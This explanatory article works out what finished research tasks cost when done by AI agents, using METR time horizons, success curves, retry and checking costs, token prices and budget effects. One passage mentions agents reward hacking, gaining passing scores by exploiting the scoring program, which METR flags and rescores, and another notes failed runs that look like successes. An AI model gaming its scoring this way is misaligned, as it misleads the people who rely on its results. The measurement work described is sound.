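# Turning AI success rates on long tasks into the cost of a finished research task

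## What it means to price a finished research task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding what to try next. AI companies use agents for programming, experiments and other parts of their own research, but the agents fail so often that the price of one run is a poor estimate of the cost of the work. Pricing a finished research task means adding up the cost of everything that goes into it, including failed runs and checking the results, and comparing the total with what a human researcher would cost.

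An AI agent's ability is usually summarized by the length of task it can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known figures of this kind, which people tend to shorten to phrases such as "it can do 10-hour tasks". This means that the agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled researcher ten hours. Suppose one run of the agent costs a tenth of the researcher's pay for those ten hours. Half the runs fail, so a success takes two runs on average, which makes the agent five times cheaper than the researcher rather than ten. The cost of a finished task also includes checking which runs succeeded. If the researcher needs five hours to check each run, checking two runs takes ten hours, and the agent's work costs more than the researcher's.

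### Task length and time horizon

*Task length* is the time a skilled human needs to do a task, regardless of how long an AI agent spends on it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues timed paid professionals as they worked through problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation is a 9-minute task. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another is a 56-minute task, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips is an 8-hour one.

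A task also has to be one piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times under the definition in METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This distinction affects cost because a lab can check the thousand problems individually and pay again only for those that went wrong, but may have to pay for the whole of a ten-hour task again if it fails in the last hour.

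Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. An agent's *success curve* gives its probability of success at each task length, and its *time horizon* is the task length at which that probability equals a chosen value. An agent should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon and four times in five on tasks at its 80% horizon. METR obtains the curve by fitting a simple formula to benchmark results. Fithian (2026) notes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the measure is attractive because it expresses an AI's capability in units that people can interpret. These units are hours of human work, which readers can understand without having seen the benchmark.

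Time horizons are also easy to misread. A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person ten hours, not to how long the agent can run unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write, test and rewrite. Multiplying the horizon by an hourly rate for computing therefore doesn't give the price of a run.

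The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. The benchmark tasks come with clear instructions, and a program scores most of the results. METR likens its human baseline to a new hire or freelance contractor who knows little about the project. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and research has plenty of such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff scored them and found none useful. A price for finished 10-hour tasks therefore covers work with a recognisable end, and it applies to the rest of a researcher's week only as far as that work is similar.

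Whether a lab should hand a task to an AI depends on what the attempts, checks and mistakes cost, which a time horizon does not measure. Being shorter than the horizon is therefore not enough to make a task worth handing over. METR (2026) makes this point in a January note on the measure's limits, written by one of the original paper's main authors. According to the note, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Others may be worth handing over at much lower rates.

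### The basic identity

The *attempt cost* of a delegated task is what one try consumes in tokens (the units of text by which AI providers charge), tools and computing for experiments, whether or not the try succeeds. The *checking cost* is the human and machine effort needed to decide whether that try succeeded. The *failure cost* covers any other damage from a failure, such as a wrong result that misleads the next experiment or a deleted dataset. It excludes the attempt, the check and the work of redoing the task, which are counted elsewhere. The *cost per completed task* is all of this spending, including spending on failures, divided by the number of tasks correctly finished.

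In the simplest case a failure does no further damage, so the failure cost is zero, and the lab just tries again until a try succeeds. Then

cost per completed task = (attempt cost + checking cost) / success probability

The cost of a try is divided by the success probability p because the lab needs 1/p tries on average to finish the task. To derive this, let N be the average number of tries. The lab always pays for one try. With probability 1 − p that try fails, and the lab is back where it started, with N more tries ahead of it on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two tries on average, and one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four. The lab also has to check every try, because only a check shows whether it worked, so the checking cost is added to the attempt cost before dividing by p.

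Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure for language models in *Cost-of-Pass*, but without the cost of checking. They divide the expected cost of one attempt by the probability of a correct answer, then compare the result with the cost of hiring a human expert for the same problem and take the lower figure as the best price available. If a model can never solve the problem, its cost per correct answer is infinite, so the best price is the expert's. Leaving out the check is reasonable for short exam-style questions with known answers, but research tasks seldom come with an answer key. Kwa and colleagues faced this problem when they had models fix real issues in METR's own code and asked its maintainers to grade the results. They recorded how long the grading took and planned a cost metric that would combine scoring effort, model cost and success rate, the same quantities as in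 the identity above.

The identity is exact only if several assumptions hold. The success curve must be known, so that the probability in the denominator is the one for the task at hand and not an average over easier tasks. The attempt cost must also be known, and it must be averaged over all tries, since a failed run can use more tokens than a successful one. The tries must be independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next try. An agent that lacks some necessary knowledge may fail the same task every time, however often it retries.

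Finally, the check has to be reliable, accepting every success and rejecting every failure. Otherwise the lab throws away good work it has paid for, or counts unfinished tasks as complete. A failed run can look like a success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business workflows such as refunds and insurance claims, and many of the failed runs ended cleanly after a series of valid actions.

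### A 10-hour task

An invented agent makes the arithmetic concrete. This *example agent* stands for no real model. Its 50% horizon is 10 hours, and its *slope* is 0.6: each time the task length doubles, the natural logarithm of its odds of success falls by 0.6. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so at 10 hours they are even. At 20 hours they have shrunk by a factor of about 0.55, which leaves a success probability of 35%, and at 40 hours the probability is 23%. In the other direction it rises to 65% at 5 hours, and it reaches 80% at about 2 hours. For a task of t hours the whole curve is

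success probability = 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × log₂(t/10)))

Human labor costs $150 an hour. One attempt by the agent costs 10% of what a human would charge for the task, and one check costs 20%.

These figures are round but not arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues' METR paper found that the best models in early 2025 had 50% horizons of around 110 minutes. A year later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the horizon at about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, though the latter estimate had very wide error bars. That would put the example agent near the frontier of early 2026 but well behind that of late 2026, when recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The attempt cost draws on the same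 METR paper, which valued human time at $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a mid-level Google engineer, and found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human price. The checking cost is the least certain figure. It covers two hours of a researcher's time for each attempt at a 10-hour task, which would be generous for code with good tests but tight for a subtle experimental result.

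A human would cost 10 × $150 = $1,500 for a 10-hour task. One attempt by the agent costs $150 and checking it costs $300, so each try costs $450. The agent succeeds half the time, so a finished task costs $450 / 0.5 = $900 on average. Dividing by the task length gives the *effective labor rate*, the cost of an hour's worth of finished human work, which is $90 for the agent and $150 for the human. The agent is 40% cheaper, a much smaller saving than the tenfold difference between the human's cost and the cost of one attempt. Most of the shortfall is due to checking, which accounts for $600 of the $900.

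Suppose a lab gives the agent a hundred such tasks. The first round of tries finishes about fifty, the second finishes about twenty-five of the remaining fifty, and so on until all hundred are done after about two hundred tries. The total is about $90,000, or $900 per task, whereas researchers would have charged $150,000. The cost of a single task can be far from that average. About half the tasks cost only $450 because the first try works, but one in eight needs at least four tries and so costs $1,800 or more, which exceeds the $1,500 a researcher would charge. A lab can therefore plan on $900 per task if it has a hundred tasks, but not if it has only one.

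The same figures give a *break-even success rate*, the success probability above which delegating is cheaper than having a human do the task. Here it is $450 / $1,500, or 30%. The example agent succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks, well above that rate. The comparison slightly favors the human, because it assumes the human is right the first time and leaves out the cost of reviewing the human's work. Erol and colleagues similarly treat their experts' answers as almost always correct. Kwa and colleagues, however, include the reviewer's time in the human cost as well when they compare models with the maintainers of a codebase. If someone spent two hours reviewing the human's work at the same $150 an hour, the human cost would rise to $1,800, twice the agent's.

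### From a benchmark result to an amount of labor

A research manager can use the effective labor rate to decide which tasks to give to AI and how much computing to buy. At an effective rate of $90 an hour, $90,000 pays for a thousand human-hours of finished work on tasks of this length, compared with six hundred if it is spent on researchers at $150 an hour.

Forecasters want the figure because AI systems that can stand in for researchers would speed up the development of better AI systems. Researcher time, as Kwa and colleagues observe, is one of the main inputs to AI research, along with computing power. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be speeding up progress at the company by a factor of two. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest tests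 of public models on abilities relevant to such a speed-up, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

A model of research progress needs a quantity of labor, so a time horizon can't be entered into it directly. One way to state that quantity is in *researcher-equivalents*, the number of human researchers whose finished output the AI labor would match. Converting a success rate into researcher-equivalents requires prices and data on what people do around the agent. METR says in its January note that turning time horizons into research speed-up requires measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for results, checking them and doing parts of the work by hand. The conversion also requires success rates at more than one task length. The example agent's work costs $90 per human-hour on 10-hour tasks, but on 40-hour tasks, with the same percentages for attempts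 and checks, it would cost about $194, and the lab would do better to hire people.

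## How success falls as tasks get longer

The rate of $194 an hour for 40-hour tasks depends on a 23% chance of success, which comes from the agent's success curve. METR builds such curves from two sets of attempts at the same tasks, one by people and one by AI agents. An error in either set changes the estimated chance of success and therefore the estimated cost of finished work.

### From timed professionals to a time horizon

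For the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Most were software tasks lasting between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems with a nominal length of eight hours, and 66 were single steps that take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Skilled professionals first made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two successes is the square root of their product. If one person takes 4 hours and another takes 9, the task's length is 6 hours. An ordinary average would be 6.5 hours, because slow attempts raise it more.

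This average excludes failed human attempts. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at tasks longer than the single steps succeeded. The researchers had no human timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the length of those themselves.

Agents then attempt the same tasks. The language model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task, while METR now makes six runs, each with a limit on tokens and time. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is based on human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, an agent has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. METR also looks for reward hacks, runs in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program. Software and staff flag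 suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

The last step is a logistic regression, which finds the S-shaped curve that best matches the successes and failures. With p for the success probability, t for the task length and h for the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = slope × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

This is the formula used earlier for the example agent, rearranged to give the log-odds of success. METR's standard method estimates h and the slope separately for each agent. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that many variants of one puzzle don't count as many independent pieces of evidence.

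Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate q:

horizon at q = h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / slope)

At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the example agent's slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below the 50% horizon, or a fifth as long. If the agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours, its 80% horizon is 2 hours. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together. With a slope of 1 the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours, and with a slope of 0.4 it would be less than an hour.

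Real agents have had slopes close to 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 0.54 and 0.69. According to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The ratio of 5.5 implies a slope of 0.56. The same post gives 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which implies a slope of 0.63. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but these figures show that an agent's 50% horizon can be several times longer than the tasks it completes dependably.

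Some evidence also suggests that one slope fits all agents. Fithian and Drew Nguyen compared METR's standard method with a version in which every agent has the same slope. The shared-slope version better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit on 11 of 12 measures. If all agents do share a slope, progress moves the curve to the right without changing its shape, and each doubling of the 50% horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success at every task length. On a 40-hour task, two doublings would raise the example agent's success rate from 23% to 50%.

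### Three curves through the same point

The logistic curve comes from the statistics of testing, where it relates a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. It offers no account of why an agent fails on longer tasks. A more mechanical account treats a task as a series of steps, any of which can ruin the whole. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour's worth of human work, a 20-hour task amounts to two 10-hour tasks in a row. An agent that gets through half of 10-hour tasks then gets through a quarter of 20-hour ones. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success decays as a radioactive substance does, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

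success probability = 2^(−t/h)

The Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last, adds one parameter, the shape k:

success probability = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

As the work goes on, the hazard stays constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Refits of METR's data give values of k of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models. The table shows all three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

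| Task length | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 87% | 77% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| 80 hours | 14% | 0.4% | 9% |

The choice of curve affects the cost of long tasks much more than that of short ones. At the example agent's costs, an hour of finished work on 2-hour tasks costs $52 to $59 across the three curves. On 40-hour tasks, it costs $194 with the logistic curve, $221 with the Weibull curve and $720 with a constant hazard. The agent's break-even success rate is 30%, so the longest task worth delegating is about 27 hours with the logistic curve, 25 with the Weibull and 17 with a constant hazard.

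A constant hazard matches METR's results poorly. It would make every agent's 50% horizon 3.1 times its 80% horizon, whereas the ratio in METR's fits is between 4 and 6. The log-odds of success would also fall by at least 0.69 with each doubling of task length, and by about 0.96 near the 50% horizon. In METR's fits, they fall by 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling. This comparison is indirect because it uses horizons METR read off logistic curves, but the Weibull refits also point to a falling hazard.

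Transcripts of failed runs suggest one reason. A constant hazard assumes that mistakes are fatal, but agents have become better at recovering from them. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failed runs, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failed runs for the later o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, a risk that is unlikely to build up steadily with each hour of work.

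Choosing between the logistic and Weibull curves is harder. Near the 50% horizon, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 has a slope of about 0.58, almost the same as the example agent's, so the two curves nearly coincide there. They separate only on tasks many times longer than the horizon. At 160 hours, the logistic curve gives a success rate of 8% and the Weibull curve gives 3%.

METR has had no tasks that long to test them on. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May it warned on its page of current measurements that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the first two rows of the table therefore cover task lengths that METR has tested, while the figures for 40 and 80 hours extrapolate a formula past the longest task in the suite.

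The curves also diverge at very high success rates. The example agent's 99% horizon would be about 9 minutes under a constant hazard, 3 minutes on the logistic curve and half a minute on the Weibull. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The benchmark is therefore least accurate at the success rates required for work in which mistakes are expensive.

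It isn't clear what a time horizon would mean for projects lasting months or years, because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work on that scale involves other people. In its January note on the limits of the measure, METR considers an agent with a 3-year horizon. Such an agent might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR can't tell which from its data, because it has no tasks in which an agent exchanges several messages with a person.

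### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

The hazard might fall because agents become more reliable as they work, but differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, but its half-life is 50 hours on half the tasks of any given length and 3.5 hours on the other half. It would succeed on about 50% of 10-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gives 50% at 10 hours would give about 6% at 40 hours. Nearly all the agent's successes at 40 hours would be on tasks with the 50-hour half-life.

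Differences of this kind are large in METR's data. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remaining third. A success rate of about 50% at this length therefore describes the whole set of tasks better than it describes any one of them.

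Fithian's analysis shows the same thing across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If runs were independent and each had the success probability that a logistic curve gives for its task length, all of a system's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. A second try at a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than the curve implies, which weakens the basic identity's assumption that tries are independent.

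Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affect the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignore the spread around it. Suppose the example agent has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, on a 2-hour task of typical difficulty. Suppose also that half of all 2-hour tasks are easier than this by 2 units of log-odds, and half are harder by the same amount. The agent succeeds on 97% of the easier tasks and 35% of the harder ones, an average of 66%. The average falls because success can rise at most 20 percentage points above 80% but can fall as many as 80 below it, so the harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it. A lab that delegates many 2-hour tasks would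 therefore pay for a success rate of 66%.

Moss's reasoning is sound, but a tenfold error looks too large for recent agents. A logistic curve fitted to all the runs already reflects some of the spread in difficulty, because those runs include the hard tasks. Fithian's most detailed model gives every task its own difficulty and then averages over the tasks of a given length, as Moss's argument requires. For the strongest systems, the resulting curve nearly coincides with the ordinary logistic curve. A tenfold shift in the 80% horizon would produce a clear gap between the two.

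### How uncertain the measurements are

The shortage of long tasks is a large source of error for strong agents. According to METR's March note, the choice of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The success rate at a given length can depend on very few tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) suspected that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of zero between two and four hours because that range contained only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. shash42 also argued that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests.

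The problem grew as models approached the limits of the suite. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that the new suite was nearly saturated by February. When agents succeed at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which success rates fall.

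Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. With a slope of 0.6, that range puts the success rate on a 10-hour task between 37% and 84%. At the example agent's costs, an hour of finished work would then cost between $54 and $123, which is cheaper than a human across the whole range. On a 40-hour task, the success rate would be between 15% and 61%, and an hour of finished work would cost between about $74 and $304, which is too wide a range for a lab to decide whether to delegate.

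The human times also contain errors. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 suite, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate, which Cotra notes is more common for long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis in November treating the human times as uncertain, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

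ErnestScribbler also included the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a 10-hour horizon into one of about 13 to 15 hours. If people often fail at long tasks, a finished human task also costs more than the hours a successful person spends on it, and the example's $1,500 for the human is too low.

Familiarity with the code could favor the human by much more. METR times newcomers to a project, whereas a lab's own staff know their code well. On issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. A task that takes a newcomer 10 hours might take a maintainer 33 minutes to 2 hours, which costs $83 to $300 at $150 an hour. The example agent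 needs two attempts per success on average, and these cost $300 before anyone has checked them. Its 40% saving is therefore relative to a newcomer, and could disappear if the alternative is someone who already knows the code.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs almost steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

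The flat stretch mainly changes the estimates for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it has little effect on the price of a 10-hour task today. It is more worrying for tasks longer than those measured, where the existing results might not reveal another flat or steep stretch. Length may also predict success poorly in other kinds of work. Fithian points out that when METR tried the method on video understanding, it found only a weak relation between how long tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds.

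The trend over time is more certain than any single horizon. If a suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next hardly changes. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested. The trend is useful for forecasting, but the cost of a finished task depends on an agent's actual success rate, which is less certain.

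### The November 2026 update

METR's latest results come from a new suite of tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues described on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal reports that the length of task the best models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. In the original paper, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or nearly seven months.

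GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at about 8 hours. Its success rate on 10-hour tasks would be 77%, and an hour of finished work at that length would cost about $59 if attempts and checks cost the same share of the human price as before. At the current pace, the 50% horizon grows from 10 hours to 40 in a little over seven months. It would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, about seven months later. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated the slower trend and expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

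The new suite extends the range of the curve, but the human times are still uncertain. Faisal writes that most of them are estimates, so any error in them directly changes the horizon. Even if the estimates are right, the three curves still diverge for tasks much longer than the horizon. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the gap between predicted success rates of 6% and 23% now appears at 160 hours.

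Models did worse on tasks that require judgment and give no quick sign of success. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they produced nothing METR could use when designing AI evaluations. They did make some progress on evaluation design. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Newsroom America attributes the weakness to training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to choices whose outcome may take months to appear, such as which research direction to pursue.

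The suite contains too few judgment tasks to show how fast models will improve at them, let alone how often models succeed at each length. A lab therefore can't use the curve for software tasks to estimate the cost of choosing a research direction. The curve may be too optimistic even for everyday work at AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the horizons at 80% success are far shorter.

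## What one attempt costs

In the example so far, one attempt costs 10% of the human price, however long the task. In practice, attempts can cost more per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones, and two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ severalfold in price. A lab can also raise the success rate by spending more on each attempt, so it can't choose the attempt cost and the success curve separately.

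### Tokens, tools and experiments

Tokens are only part of the cost of an attempt. Outside services may also charge for the tools an agent uses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, counts paid web searches and domain-name lookups as well as tokens. Research agents also run experiments, such as training a small model, which take time on graphics chips (GPUs).

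The token bill tends to grow faster than the length of the run. A language model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold sends it the run's history at every step. Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, list the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5 as $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output.

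Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 200 and its tools return 800. At GPT-5's prices, a run of 100 steps costs $0.92, and $0.62 of that pays for rereading old text. A run of 200 steps costs $3.09, about 3.4 times as much, and $2.49 of that pays for rereading.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. They had eight models from 2025 work through 500 software issues four times each. The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. When they broke down the bill for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though cached tokens are by far the cheapest kind.

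A scaffold can slow this growth by summarizing or deleting old parts of the history. Once the history stops growing, each step costs about the same, and the total rises in proportion to the number of steps. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) tested a scaffold that deletes old material when the history reaches a set limit. Attempts with a limit of about 50,000 tokens cost as little as a third as much as those with limits above 120,000, with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to reread code. The cost of an attempt therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and a different scaffold could change it severalfold.

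If the cost of an attempt grew faster than task length, the example agent's long tasks would be much more expensive. With a cost that rose with the square of task length and was still $150 at 10 hours, an attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $2,400 instead of $600, and an hour of finished work would cost $389 instead of $194. On 2-hour tasks, an hour of finished work would cost $41 instead of $56, because short attempts would be cheaper than the fixed 10% implies.

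### The same task at different prices

The attempt cost is an average, and runs of the same task can vary widely. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files.

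Failures tend to cost more than successes. All eight models solved 230 of the tasks, and no model solved any of another 100. GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens per task on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, and Kimi K2 used about two million more. Part of the gap must come from the unsolved tasks being harder, but the models also seemed unable to detect when they couldn't solve a task and stop.

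A lab that estimates the cost of an attempt from its successful runs alone will therefore underestimate it. Suppose a successful attempt at a 10-hour task costs the example agent $120 and a failed one costs $180. The average is $150, as before, and a finished task costs $900, but using the $120 figure would give $840. The error grows with task length because more of the runs fail. On 40-hour tasks, where 77% of attempts fail, the average attempt costs $664 instead of $600 if successes again cost 20% less than the original figure and failures 20% more.

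The time a person needs for a task is also a weak predictor of how many tokens an agent will use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each issue would take a developer, and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. A figure such as "10% of the human price" can be right on average across a large batch of tasks but far off for any one of them.

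Asking the agent to estimate its cost beforehand doesn't solve this problem. When the researchers had models inspect a task and estimate their own token use, the estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model guessed too low. For Sonnet 4.5, making the estimate cost about a third as much as doing the task. A spending limit on each run protects better against a very expensive failure, but it also stops some runs that would have succeeded.

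### Why a time horizon has no price

METR doesn't publish a price with its time horizons because it wants to measure the best a model can do, whatever the cost. Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. Every model they studied did better with a larger token budget, but most stopped improving far below the limit. METR still checks after each evaluation that the model had enough tokens.

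This approach suits a measure of ability, but the total bill is a poor guide to what the ability costs, because some models barely reach their plateau within the budget while others use many times more than they need. METR explained this to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in 2025, when he asked for cost data to find out whether AI work was getting cheaper or more expensive as horizons grew.

In December 2025, Ord estimated the price another way, using a chart METR had released with its GPT-5 results. The chart shows the 50% horizon that each agent reaches at different budgets per task. Ord divided budget by horizon to get the cost of an attempt per hour of human work, whether or not the attempt succeeds. By this method, an agent that needs $20 per task to reach a 2-hour horizon costs $10 an hour.

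On a chart with logarithmic scales, the slope of an agent's curve is the percentage by which its horizon grows when the budget grows by 1%. A larger budget lowers the hourly cost while the slope is above 1 and raises it once the slope is below 1, so the hourly cost is lowest where the slope equals 1. Ord calls this point the "sweet spot". He places the saturation point where the slope has fallen to 0.1, meaning a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

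| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per human-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |

These values are from 2025, and the models are now old. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord inferred from this that part of the progress in horizons might come from heavier spending. If so, the best models would be too expensive to use when they first reached a given horizon.

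The highest figures are the least reliable. METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and Ord suspected that their true costs were several times lower. The method also overstates the cost of a typical run, because it divides the budget on METR's chart by the agent's 50% horizon. That budget is a ceiling for each run, and most runs stop well below it. The 50% horizon depends partly on the agent's successes at tasks longer than the horizon, which need a high ceiling.

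Another problem is that METR didn't run the agents separately at each budget. Greenblatt (2026), commenting on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, pointed out that the curves show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early. An agent that knew its budget from the start might achieve more with the same money.

METR's published run data, which include token counts, give much lower costs. At public token prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. On tasks near the 50% horizon of each successive leading model, successful runs have cost about 3% as much as human labor, and this share has not trended upward as horizons have grown. These figures exclude failed runs, which cost considerably more than successful ones for some reasoning models, such as o3. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that rising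 costs have driven the growth in horizons.

The choice between these estimates makes only a modest difference until the attempt cost approaches the human wage. If an attempt cost 3% of that wage, the example agent's finished work on 10-hour tasks would cost $69 an hour instead of $90, because checking makes up most of the price. At o3's $350 per human-hour, it would cost $760.

### Success depends on the budget

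If a larger budget raises the success rate, a success curve describes an agent at only one level of spending. To measure how strong this effect is, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models token limits well above the usual ones and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first submitted a correct answer (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

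| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Tested limit | Average gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

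The programming benchmarks gained least, partly because their usual limits were already high. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. On a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached a limit of 50 million tokens.

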